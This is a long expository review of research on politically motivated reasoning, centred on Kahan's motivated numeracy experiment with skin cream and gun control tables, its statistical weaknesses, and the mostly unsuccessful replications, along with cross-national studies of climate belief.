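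Pennycook and colleagues scored reasoning ability by combining three tests, which measured cognitive reflection, whether people think they should change their minds in response to evidence, and how profound they found randomly generated sentences (low ratings raised the score). The relationship between this score and belief differed by party on 12 of the 17 topics. But it ran in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans on only three topics (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang), and only in the second sample.

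More often, people with higher scores were closer to the scientific position whatever their party. Counting each party separately in each sample, 40 of the 68 correlations were positive, 22 were indistinguishable from zero and 6 were negative. Three of the negative ones came from an ambiguous statement about people who reverse a gender transition. The other three were for Republicans in the second sample, on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. On vaccines, the correlation was 0.37 for Democrats and 0.31 for Republicans in the first sample, and 0.46 and 0.48 in the second.

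The three negative correlations among Republicans may be partly due to careless answers. Nearly half the participants in the second sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers kept their answers in the analysis. A careless participant who agrees with every statement will call random sentences profound, which lowers their reasoning score, and will also agree that the planet is warming. Enough such participants would make low-scoring Republicans look more accepting of climate science than they are.

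Pennycook and colleagues conclude that the evidence for identity-protective cognition is weak, because they count only opposite slopes for the two parties as support for it. That test seems too strict. If reasoning ability helps people both understand the science and defend their side, the two effects will reinforce each other in the party that accepts the science and may cancel out in the other. Acceptance would then rise with reasoning ability in one party and stay flat in the other, which is what the researchers often found. They allow that this pattern fits motivated reasoning in a broad sense but point out that a flat line can have many causes.

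On the pay gap, the researchers scored the answer more common among Republicans as the scientific one. Reasoning ability was correlated with that answer among Republicans (0.22 and 0.32 in the two samples) but not among Democrats (0.00 and 0.02). On ambiguity in biological sex, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.29 among Democrats and close to zero among Republicans. The correlation can therefore be near zero in either party when the position that the researchers count as scientific is unwelcome to that party.

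### Asking people to think politically

Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 participants in the final analyses. Each person read six arguments, three supporting the view that humans are causing harmful climate change and three opposing it, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. The researchers told half the participants to "view the information through a political lens" and warned them that they would later have to explain their party allegiance. If skilled reasoners are especially good at using reasoning to serve political motives, this instruction should have widened the partisan gap most among them.

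The table shows how many points higher people rated congenial arguments than uncongenial ones, according to the published regression models. It compares people who got none of the cognitive reflection problems right with people who got them all right.

| Experiment | No instruction, none right | No instruction, all right | Political instruction, none right | Political instruction, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
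| First | 9 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Second | 6 | 38 | 16 | 21 |

Without the instruction, the most reflective people favoured their own side's arguments far more than the least reflective did. Kahan's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if reflective people began with firmer views about the climate. The instruction increased the bias of the least reflective and reduced that of the most reflective, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The evidence for this difference was marginal in the first experiment (*p* = 0.08) and strong in the second (*p* = 0.002).

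How much this damages the theory depends on how the instruction affected participants. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that it may have made participants notice their own bias, which the more reflective ones then tried to correct. If so, the experiments did not strengthen the intended motive. An unconscious wish to stay loyal to one's group may also work quite differently from an instruction to think about politics. The results do suggest that reflective people can set some of their bias aside, which would be surprising if they used their skill only to defend their group.

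### How the choice of topics affects the conclusion

A researcher who studies only climate change and evolution will find that politics and religion matter a great deal and that knowledge seems to help little. In Pennycook and colleagues' first sample, belief on the four topics where liberals are closer to the scientific position correlated at −0.46 with ideology and only 0.18 with science knowledge. On the other 13 topics, the correlations were 0.13 for ideology and 0.31 for knowledge. Pennycook and colleagues are right that nobody should draw conclusions about science in general from those four topics alone.

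The study's own overall figures also depend on which topics it included. Across all 17 topics, ideology had a correlation of only −0.14 with pro-science belief. But liberals hold the more pro-science view on some of these topics and conservatives on others, so the differences largely cancel out. Four of the topics were alternative remedies, such as essential oils and detox treatments, over which the parties barely differ. Adding four more like them would make political division look rarer still, even though division over climate change would be the same. No complete list of scientific topics exists from which to draw a fair sample, so neither study can show how common the pattern is.

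Topics that divide the parties are a better test of whether the gap is wider among able reasoners. In the first sample, five topics had a correlation with party or ideology of at least 0.20: global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, ambiguity in biological sex and the pay gap. On all five, in both samples, reasoning ability was more closely associated with the scientific position in the party that already leaned towards it than in the other party. This agrees with Drummond and Fischhoff's findings, which came from different measures and different people. The survey claim therefore holds for several divided topics in the United States, but there is little sign of it where the parties agree.

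Kahan and his colleagues had always said that the pattern is rare, so finding many undivided topics does not contradict them, though it does limit what the pattern implies for education. Pennycook and colleagues recommend teaching basic science and critical thinking, and their correlations for vaccines and genetically modified food are at least consistent with that advice. On climate change, the correlation between science knowledge and belief was only 0.05 in one sample and 0.15 in the other, so a general science course might do little there even if no one resisted it.

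### Climate belief outside the United States

In the largest comparison of countries, *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020) analysed three sets of surveys, covering 22, 25 and 45 countries. They examined whether more educated people are more likely to accept climate change on both the left and the right, and whether the answer depends on how developed a country is, as measured by its health, education and income.

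In most countries, better-educated people were more likely to accept climate change or take it seriously. *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world* reports that in highly developed countries this was true on both the left and the right, but the relationship was weaker on the right. In 22 European countries, for instance, the coefficient linking education to awareness that the climate is changing was 0.30 for people with left-wing views on cultural questions and 0.16 for those with right-wing views. Awareness rises with education in both groups, but more on the left, so the gap between them is wider among more educated Europeans.

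In poorer countries, the political gap over climate change did not widen with education as it did in the United States. Czarnek and colleagues grouped countries by carbon emissions per person. In high-emission countries, education was associated with seeing climate change as serious among people on the left (0.07) but hardly at all among people on the right (0.01). In low-emission countries, which tend to be poorer, it was associated with that view on both sides, slightly more strongly on the right (0.11) than on the left (0.08).

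Science in Poland's *Education and political views* reports that educated right-wingers accept climate change less than other right-wingers do only in cases the research team calls "very rare and mainly confined to the American context". Even in the United States, the Pew and Gallup surveys gave mixed evidence of this pattern.

In other comparisons, English-speaking countries stand out as a group. *Anomalous Anglophones?* (Smith and Mayer, 2018) used 2010 surveys from 20 countries. Party and free-market ideology were most strongly related to seeing climate change as dangerous in the United States, Canada, Great Britain and New Zealand. The relationship was weaker in Western Europe and limited in formerly communist countries. Education also changed this relationship most in the English-speaking countries.

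Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, found that among 10,641 people in 26 countries, those on the right trusted climate scientists less than those on the left, especially in English-speaking countries and in richer and more democratic ones. The difference was larger among the more educated, but the researchers describe this effect as small and uncertain.

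These national differences suggest that education or skill does not polarise people by itself. Schools in both Poland and the United States teach reasoning and numeracy. The countries differ more in whether parties and the media have made climate change a mark of political identity. Kahan's theory is consistent with these differences because it applies only after a belief has become such a mark.

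### Which topics divide Europeans

Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, used survey answers from 5,306 people in ten European countries, collected between June 2022 and February 2023. Respondents rated their trust in six statements by scientists from 0 to 10. Human-caused climate change divided left and right most, but the correlation between being further right and trusting the statement was only −0.21. The correlation was −0.05 for the statement that antibiotics do not work against viruses and 0.03 for the safety of genetically modified crops.

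Rekker then separated distrust of a particular claim from distrust of science in general. People on the right trusted science as a whole slightly less, which lowered their trust in almost every claim. After allowing for this, people on the right were still more sceptical about climate change, and people on the left were more sceptical about genetically modified crops. The left's greater general trust had partly hidden its scepticism about the crops. Supporters of populist parties also distrusted science, and this seemed to follow mainly from their distrust of parliaments, courts and other institutions.

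Trust in science mattered a good deal, as in the American data. In Rekker's model, people whose trust in science is one standard deviation higher trust the climate claim about a third of a standard deviation more. Slightly less than half of that difference arises because they also tend to trust environmental science more. The model assumes that general trust shapes trust in specific claims and not the reverse, which a survey taken at one time cannot confirm. The study also does not show whether knowledge widens the political gap, because Rekker adjusted for education but did not test whether it changed the effect of ideology.

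*Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) used a survey from the Netherlands' 2021 election that asked people how likely it is that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Those most opposed to climate measures said 37% on average, and those most in favour said 91%. This gap was about 14 points wider among people with higher education, and about 31 points wider among people who were very interested in politics than among those who were not interested.

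After the researchers accounted for other differences between people, including hostility to political opponents, the extra gap shrank to about 5 points for education, which could be due to chance, and about 16 points for political interest. Following politics therefore seems to matter more than schooling, at least in the Netherlands. This fits the explanation based on exposure to political argument, though people with strong views may also take more interest in politics. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, another recent comparison, reports similar evidence from eight countries. Left and right differed more among politicians than among ordinary citizens, while politicians' average belief in human-caused climate change was only slightly higher.

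The Dutch survey also asked people to estimate what share of the population were immigrants or the children of immigrants. Opponents of immigration gave higher figures than supporters, but the gap was no wider among the highly educated or the politically interested. Immigration was a central issue in Dutch politics, so an issue's political importance is not enough to produce the pattern. Perhaps few people know which figure their side favours, or feel that guessing 25% rather than 35% reveals anything about them.

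Results from Italy seem to conflict with this. For *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2022), Savadori, Dickson and colleagues surveyed 551 residents of Trento in 2019 and divided them into egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists. On a five-point scale of favourable attitudes to immigration, the estimated gap between the two groups was 0.33 among people who answered one of five numeracy questions correctly and 0.89 among those who answered all five. The gap also widened as scores on tests of science and economics rose.

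In the study by Savadori and colleagues, hierarchical individualists' attitudes to immigration barely varied with their scores on any test. The gap widened because egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were more favourable. The abstract says that hierarchical individualists with higher scores were more concerned about immigration, but the results do not support this. Unlike the Dutch study, it mostly measured whether people saw immigration as good or bad, a question on which there is no scientific consensus. Two people can know the same facts about immigration and still disagree about it because one cares more about equality and the other about social order.

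## The skin cream and gun control experiment

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested the claim that more skilled reasoners interpret the same data with more political bias. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they came from a gun control study. The researchers released a working paper that September, and *Behavioural Public Policy* published the final version in 2017. The experiment became the best-known evidence for motivated numeracy, the reported finding that numeracy helps people read data correctly only when the result agrees with their views. Several later studies did not find this pattern, including Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).

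The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants, who answered nine numeracy questions and got 3.7 right on average. Kahan and colleagues combined party and ideology into a single political scale, and used "liberal Democrat" and "conservative Republican" for people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average, respectively. People on the right scored slightly higher on numeracy, by 0.3 of a correct answer.

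### How the table works

In the skin cream story, medical researchers gave a new cream to one group of patients with a rash and nothing to another group. After two weeks they counted how many people in each group had got better or worse. Participants read in the instructions that rashes sometimes heal or worsen without treatment. The table below shows one version of the results. Participants saw only the four counts, not the last two columns.

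| Group | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The correct method is to compare the two groups' rates of improvement. Among patients who used the cream, 223 out of 298 got better, or 74.8%. Among the others, 107 out of 128 did, or 83.6%. Patients did better without the cream, so the correct answer is that its users were more likely to get worse. Rough ratios are enough to show this, since about three patients improved for every one who got worse with the cream, and about five without it.

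Earlier research had found that most people take one of two shortcuts instead of comparing the rates. Some look only at the top row, see that far more cream users got better (223) than got worse (75), and conclude that the cream works without checking how patients fared without it. Others look only at the left-hand column and see that more people got better with the cream (223) than without it (107), but this is only because more than twice as many people used it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that someone who compares 223 with 107 will do worse than someone who guesses.

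A second version swapped the two column headings but left the numbers in place, so that 223 became the number of cream users who got worse. In this version, 74.8% of users got worse, compared with 83.6% of non-users, so the correct answer is that the cream helps, though someone using either shortcut would conclude that it does harm.

The other two versions used the same numbers for a story about a city government considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without such a ban, and the columns showed how many cities had a decrease or an increase in crime over the next year. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

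| Story | Heading above 223 and 107 | Answer from either shortcut | Correct answer | Who should welcome the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Rash got better | Cream helps | Cream harms | Neither side |
| Skin cream | Rash got worse | Cream harms | Cream helps | Neither side |
| Gun ban | Decrease in crime | Ban reduces crime | Ban increases crime | Conservative Republicans |
| Gun ban | Increase in crime | Ban increases crime | Ban reduces crime | Liberal Democrats |

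The design lets researchers tell bias from lack of skill. Someone who is bad with numbers should struggle with every version, while someone who reads the table with a political bias should do better when the correct answer suits their side, even though the arithmetic is the same.

### What the two theories predicted

Both theories predicted that numerate people would do better with the skin cream, and both allowed for some political difference over guns. Kahan and colleagues thought that the science comprehension thesis could explain this difference as a product of quick, intuitive thinking. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) suggest that the difference could also fit the thesis because people who cannot make sense of the table may fall back on what they already believe.

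As in the 2012 survey, the theories made opposite predictions about the most capable people. The science comprehension thesis predicted that the gap between the parties would shrink as numeracy rose. The theory of identity-protective cognition predicted that it would grow, because numerate people would do much better than others when the correct answer suited their politics but hardly any better when it did not.

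### What the participants answered

Overall, 59% chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. In the skin cream version, political outlook made no meaningful difference, and numeracy helped only at a high level. Among people who got at least four numeracy questions right, 48% read the table correctly, compared with 75% of those who got seven or more right, roughly the top tenth.

Only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly about the gun ban, compared with 75% about the skin cream. Politics may not be the only reason for the drop. In the skin cream story, researchers decided who received the treatment, whereas cities chose for themselves whether to ban concealed weapons. A reader who knows some statistics has good reason to be warier of the second kind of study. Participants only had to say which cities were more likely to see crime fall, so these doubts should not have affected their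 answers, but for some people they may have. But this difference would not explain why people made more mistakes when the correct answer went against their own side.

The next table gives the percentage of people who would answer correctly according to the published regression model. "Low" means three numeracy questions answered correctly and "high" means seven. The figures come from rounded coefficients, so they can differ by a percentage point or two from the simulations in the paper.

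| Person and version | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat, ban reduced crime (congenial) | 40 | 72 |
| Conservative Republican, ban increased crime (congenial) | 63 | 86 |
| Liberal Democrat, ban increased crime (uncongenial) | 35 | 46 |
| Conservative Republican, ban reduced crime (uncongenial) | 19 | 20 |
| Skin cream, average of both versions | 31 | 64 |

Kahan and colleagues compared people whose political views fit the correct answer with people whose views conflicted with it. At low numeracy, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, with a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points. At high numeracy, the gap was 45 points, plus or minus 14. The gap was 20 points wider at high numeracy than at low, plus or minus 16. The published article prints these figures with a percent sign, as in "45% more likely", which a reader could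 mistake for a ratio. Their working paper gives the same figures in percentage points.

The gap widened because numeracy helped much more with results that fit people's politics. For those results, high numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 32 percentage points for liberal Democrats and 21 for conservative Republicans in the paper's simulations. For results that went against their politics, the gains were 11 and 3 points, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

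Popular accounts often overstate this finding. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote the journalist Ezra Klein: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them". Numerate people did lose more accuracy than others when an uncongenial gun result replaced the skin cream, because they had read the skin cream result more accurately to begin with. But they were no worse than less numerate people at reading the uncongenial result. Averaged over the four gun rows of the table, accuracy rises from 39% at low numeracy to 56% at high numeracy. Even on these estimates, a more numerate public would read the gun data correctly more often, though it would also be more divided about what the data showed.

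### The proposed mechanism

Kahan and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people start with a shortcut because careful calculation takes effort. If the shortcut gives a welcome answer, they stop there, and numerate people make the same mistake as everyone else. If the answer is unwelcome, they have a motive to look again. Numerate people can then work out the rates and discover that the data support their side, but less numerate people often cannot.

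A numerate conservative who sees that crime increased in 223 cities with a ban might notice the large number, conclude that bans increase crime, and stop there. A numerate liberal looking at the same table might suspect that something is wrong and work out that crime increased in an even larger share of the cities without a ban. Both reach the answer that suits their side, but only the liberal reads the table correctly.

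A simpler explanation is that people ignored the numbers and chose their party's answer. Kahan and colleagues reject this because choosing the party's answer takes no mathematical skill. If everyone had done it, participants with low numeracy would have been right as often as those with high numeracy when the correct answer suited their party. They were right far less often (about 52% against 79%, averaging the two parties). Many of them apparently looked at the numbers, took a shortcut and accepted an answer that their own side would dislike.

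This argument rules out the idea that everyone guessed along party lines, but not the idea that some people did. Suppose that a share *g* of participants give their party's answer without using the numbers, and that the rest solve the problem with probability *s*. The proportion who answer correctly is then

*g + (1 − g)s* when the result is congenial, and *(1 − g)s* when it is not.

The success rates for congenial and uncongenial results differ by *g*. For low numeracy, if *g* is 25% and *s*, the success rate with the skin cream, is 31%, the formulas give 48% correct for congenial results and 23% for uncongenial ones. These are close to the regression model's averages of 52% and 27%. For high numeracy, if *g* is 45% and *s* is 64%, the formulas give 80% and 35%, and the model's averages are 79% and 33%.

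The figures are therefore also consistent with some people giving their party's answer and everyone else treating the gun problem just like the skin cream problem. For this explanation to work, people with higher numeracy must give their party's answer more often, perhaps because they follow politics more closely and have firmer views on guns. Since *g* can take whatever value fits, the match does not show that this explanation is true. But Kahan and colleagues report only which answer people chose, so their results cannot show whether numerate people calculated selectively or were simply readier to give their side's answer.

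Some participants may also have misunderstood the task. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, note that people find it hard to separate what a piece of evidence implies from what they believe overall. A participant who thinks gun bans reduce crime might give that answer because one table has not changed their mind.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre object that the proposed mechanism, even if correct, does not involve motivated reasoning as Kahan defines it. On his definition, people reasoning in a politically motivated way give evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits their group's position. Nobody does this under the proposed mechanism. The numerate liberal reasons correctly, and the numerate conservative makes an ordinary mistake by using a shortcut that also misleads people about skin cream. Politics affects only how hard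 each of them tries. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason without motivated reasoning, and conclude that the result supports identity-protective cognition less than Kahan believes.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how broadly one defines motivated reasoning. Someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with a one-sided set of beliefs, even if each check is fair. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning included biased searches of memory, and stopping a calculation early is similar. Either way, the objection matters for what might reduce the bias. A clearer table or a reason to check the answer could help if people misread the table because they stop too soon, but neither would do much good if they give less weight to any evidence that threatens their group.

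The mechanism also depends on the table being misleading. Baker and colleagues point out that Kahan's team used only difficult problems in which both shortcuts fail. If the shortcut gives the correct answer instead, people who welcome that answer will stop there and be right, while numerate people who dislike it will calculate and get the same answer. They may then look for another reason to dismiss the study, but they will not have misread the numbers. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect numeracy to widen the gap when a graph or table can be read correctly at a glance, as scientists usually want theirs to be.

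### How strong the statistical evidence is

The most important figure, the 20-point increase in the gap, has a margin of error of 16 points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points, which would hardly matter, to 36 points, which would more than double the gap found at low numeracy. The corresponding regression term has a *p*-value of about 0.03, so the result narrowly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

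The margin is wide because few participants were highly numerate. About 110 people got seven or more questions right. If equal numbers of people saw each of the four versions, about 55 of those 110 saw a gun table, or roughly 14 for each combination of political side and version. The regression estimate also draws on everyone else's answers, but it depends on the model correctly describing people at the top of the numeracy scale.

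Kahan and colleagues say that their sample was large enough to detect even small effects, such as a correlation of 0.10, so a non-significant result can count as evidence of no effect. But the difference between two gaps is much harder to measure. With a margin of error of 16 points, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least about 23 points. The same problem affects the claim that numeracy did not help with uncongenial results. For liberal Democrats, the estimated gain was 11 points, plus or minus 20, so the true gain could be as large as 31 points, almost the same as their estimated gain with congenial results.

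The researchers also chose part of their model after looking at the data. Their plots suggested that numeracy made little difference to accuracy until people got about five to seven numeracy questions right, after which accuracy rose. They added the square of numeracy to the regression, which lets the line curve, and found that this fitted the answers better than a straight line. When researchers use the same data to choose a model and test their hypothesis, the margins of error tend to be too narrow.

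This probably did not create the main finding. Kahan and colleagues predicted a wider gap from their theory, and a curve is plausible for a problem that only skilled people can solve. They also tested whether the curve differed by political outlook, and left that term out after finding that it did not improve the model. The choice of three and seven correct answers as "low" and "high" makes little difference. At one standard deviation below and above the average numeracy score, the published coefficients give gaps of about 17 and 39 points, an increase of 22. However, the published regressions include politics only in the curved model, so readers cannot see how much the estimate would change with a straight line.

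### An unexpected difference between the two gun tables

Kahan and colleagues did not expect one of the largest effects in their data. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points (plus or minus 12) more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. In the regression model, such a person has about a 53% chance of answering correctly when the ban increased crime and a 28% chance when it reduced crime. The researchers suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a gun ban not to work, and so would be suspicious when a shortcut led them to conclude that the ban had reduced crime, and would look at the table again.

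Later results make it doubtful that opinions about guns were responsible. Yu and Opfer gave the same kinds of problem to 1,000 American adults in 2021 and found the opposite. The odds of a correct answer were only about a quarter as high when the ban increased crime as when it reduced crime. Participants were also much less accurate when the cream made rashes worse than when it helped, which suggests that they leaned towards the answer "decrease" whatever the topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar experiment with 1,114 participants. In some scenarios, swapping the headings greatly affected accuracy even though Democrats and Republicans answered alike. Swapping the headings can evidently make a problem easier or harder for reasons unrelated to politics.

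The difference between the versions cannot by itself produce the partisan gap, because the researchers compared people from both sides who saw the same version. But if Kahan and colleagues are right about what caused that difference, an expectation shared by people of all political outlooks changed accuracy by 26 points without any influence from group loyalty. Among less numerate partisans, accuracy differed by about as much between congenial and uncongenial results, so prior beliefs may explain the partisan gap as well.

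## Attempts to replicate the numeracy finding

The gun control experiment appeared to show that people misread results that conflict with their political views, and that this bias grows with numeracy. The first finding could hold without the second, because people at every level of numeracy could be equally biased. Only the second would mean that skill with numbers deepens political disagreement. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found the bias but did not find that it grew with numeracy.

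In one study, 76 students at Brown University interpreted nine invented studies, six on political topics and three on neutral ones. The main analysis covered five of the nine, including political ones on gun control, anti-bias training for police, and affirmative action. The test of whether bias grew with numeracy included only the 55 students who had seen at least one neutral, one congenial and one uncongenial result. Among students who answered without help, those with high numeracy scores were 25 percentage points more accurate on congenial results than on uncongenial ones, and those with low scores were 26 points more accurate.

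### The argument over the sample

Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect. Kahan objected by email in August 2017, and the exchange appears in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Kahan argued that the study had too few participants, with too little variety in their politics and numeracy, to test his finding. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman conceded that they could have recruited more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the report because each student had answered several problems and the results looked systematic. Gelman sided with Kahan and thought the study might have been too noisy to reveal much.

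The psychologist Mark Brandt, writing on the website of Kahan's research group, identified the weakness in Sloman's defence. Extra problems make it easier to detect differences between kinds of problem, but the dispute was about how people with high numeracy differ from people with low numeracy, and extra problems do not increase the number of people in the study.

Measuring how much the bias grows with numeracy takes a larger sample than measuring the overall bias with the same precision. Suppose *N* people each read one political table, half of them are highly numerate, half of each numeracy group see a congenial result, and about 50% answer correctly. The margin of error is then about 196/√*N* percentage points for the overall bias and 392/√*N* for its growth with numeracy. The second margin is twice as large because the growth is the difference between two gaps, each measured in only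 half the participants.

With 55 people, the margin of error is 26 points for the bias and 53 points for its growth with numeracy. With 500 people, the margins are 9 and 18 points. The margin for growth is still wide, since the original experiment estimated that growth at only 20 points. Researchers need four times as many people to measure the growth as precisely as the bias. Ballarini and Sloman's estimates were somewhat more precise than the formula suggests, because each student answered several problems, but probably not precise enough to rule out growth of 20 points.

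A non-significant result from a small study can agree with a significant one from a larger study. A reader of Gelman's post recalled a classroom problem from the psychologists Rosenthal and Rosnow in which one researcher tests 60 people and finds an effect (*p* = 0.03). Another tests 20, finds no significant effect (*p* = 0.25) and reports a failed replication, although the two effects are almost exactly the same size.

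Kahan was also right about the students' politics. Only 1% called themselves conservative, so Ballarini and Sloman could not compare how liberals and conservatives read the same table. They could only compare results liberals would welcome with results they would not. If people of all political outlooks expect anti-bias training to reduce police shootings, that shared expectation would look like liberal bias in such a sample.

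His complaint about numeracy is less convincing. The students got 6.25 of nine questions right on average, compared with 3.7 on a similar test in the original experiment, and nearly half of them got at least seven right. Kahan's theory predicts the widest gap among people who score this high, and the original sample contained few of them.

Kahan and Peters answered the critics in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017), reporting a successful replication of their own with 1,596 people. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues say that replications by other laboratories would be more persuasive. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, the original team has also argued that a proper test needs a large sample of typical Americans, and that small samples of easily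 recruited volunteers may explain the failed replications.

### Later experiments on other topics and in other countries

In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed three more successful replications. Nurse and Grant gave 504 Australians a problem about climate change. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on topics including health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage, and Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun regulation. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues counted only Nurse and Grant's study as a successful independent replication, alongside six failures and three mixed results.

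Part of the disagreement may come from loose use of the term "motivated numeracy". Connor and colleagues write that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", but add in the same sentence that they found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. They reproduced the general bias, but not the part that makes Kahan's theory distinctive. A reader who sees only the first half of their sentence would mistakenly count the study as a success for his theory.

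The 746 participants, most of them British, read a table about either the skin cream or a stricter entry policy for immigrants. Depending on the version, the immigration table showed that the policy had either reduced or increased radicalisation. Cultural worldviews influenced how people read this table (*p* = 0.03 and 0.04 on the two scales), but numeracy did not noticeably strengthen that influence (*p* = 0.72 and 0.87).

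This is weak evidence against the bias growing with numeracy. Connor and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could not afford to. They calculated that with the smaller sample they could reliably detect growth only if it explained nearly twice as much of the variation in answers as the general bias did. Every participant had also first spent about ten minutes researching the topic online. No comparison group skipped this task, so it is unclear whether it changed the result.

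Swedish researchers tested the finding with tables on whether crime rises in communities that take in refugees. In an experiment with 1,015 people, participants who saw themselves mainly as Swedes were 19 points more accurate than self-described world citizens when the table linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less accurate when it linked refugees to less crime. More numerate people were, if anything, less biased. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the refugee question with 1,211 participants and added one on whether companies with gender quotas perform worse.

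Strömbäck and colleagues also found a general bias. Participants who leaned towards a Swedish identity were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to see that crime had fallen, and those who put equality before employers' free choice were 13 points less likely to see that companies with quotas had done worse. They also report that numeracy reduced the bias about refugees and increased the bias about quotas. In their regression model, the gap over refugees between the two ends of the attitude scale shrinks from about 39 points among people who got no numeracy questions right to about 11 among those who got all seven right. The gap over quotas grows from about 9 points to about 34.

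But neither interaction is significant even at the loose 10% level, so both trends could be due to chance and the bias could be unrelated to numeracy. The researchers also showed everyone the same version of each political table, so they could not check whether the trend reversed when the table favoured the other side, as it should if numeracy changes political bias.

The same experiment tested the role of reasoning more directly by giving half the participants only 45 seconds per table. On Kahan's account, numerate people need time to look past a shortcut that gives an unwelcome answer, so time pressure should reduce bias. The time limit lowered accuracy by about 18 points on refugees and 7 on quotas. The gap between the groups shrank slightly on both topics, as the theory predicts, but the change was not statistically significant.

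For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, researchers from the same university, Linköping, gave American Democrats and Republicans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine in October 2020. The two parties' accuracy hardly differed on any version of any table, so the study did not find even a general bias that numeracy could increase. It may have been hard to tell which results each side would welcome. The researchers expected Democrats to favour evidence of vaccine side effects because Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, had expressed doubts about a vaccine released by the Trump administration. If some participants did not see the results that way, the experiment could have missed a real bias.

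Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, meaning that they committed to a plan before analysing the data. Later researchers describe its results differently. Stagnaro and colleagues call them mixed. Strömbäck and colleagues, three of whom worked on the replication, write that it did not successfully replicate the finding about numeracy. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite it as support for the general bias. These descriptions are compatible if Persson and colleagues found the bias but no convincing evidence that it increases with numeracy.

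Stagnaro and colleagues also class the results of Guay and Johnston (2022) as mixed. That study mainly examined whether conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined it, quote its conclusion that there is "little evidence" for such a difference.

The table summarises the experiments whose sample sizes are known. In one of them, an American experiment with 1,202 online volunteers, the researchers varied how hard the data tables were to read.

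| Experiment | Participants | Political topic | General bias? | Did it grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 American students | guns, police training, affirmative action | yes | no |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | guns | yes | yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | climate change | yes | yes |
| First Swedish experiment | 1,015 Swedes | refugees and crime | yes | no |
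| Tables of varied difficulty | 1,202 Americans | guns, health care, welfare, climate change | yes | no |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | immigration policy | yes | no |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | 1,211 Swedes | refugees and crime, gender quotas | yes | no clear pattern |
| *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* | 1,114 Americans | COVID-19 measures | no | no |

Counting successes and failures can mislead, because most of these samples were too small to rule out a modest increase in bias with numeracy. Hutmacher and colleagues, for example, found no significant effect of numeracy on bias in their first British study of carbon regulation, and they describe that result as inconclusive. But if bias grew with numeracy as much as the original experiment suggested, most of the non-significant estimates should still show some increase. Some are close to zero, and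 others suggest that more numerate people are less biased.

### A larger and more typical American sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer the objection that earlier critics had not tested enough typical Americans. In January 2022 they surveyed 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling to represent the US population. One of the original authors agreed that the panel was representative enough. The researchers preregistered their analysis.

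Each participant gave an opinion on one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes) and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a relevant policy with cities that had not. The table used the same four numbers as the original experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues did not include a skin cream version, which isn't needed to test whether bias grows with numeracy.

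Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result was congenial. Numeracy improved accuracy by nearly the same amount for congenial results (0.111) and uncongenial ones (0.110). The interaction between numeracy and congeniality was 0.002 (*p* = 0.94), and it was also close to zero for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately. The conclusion did not change when the researchers allowed the effect of numeracy to be nonlinear, as Kahan and colleagues had done.

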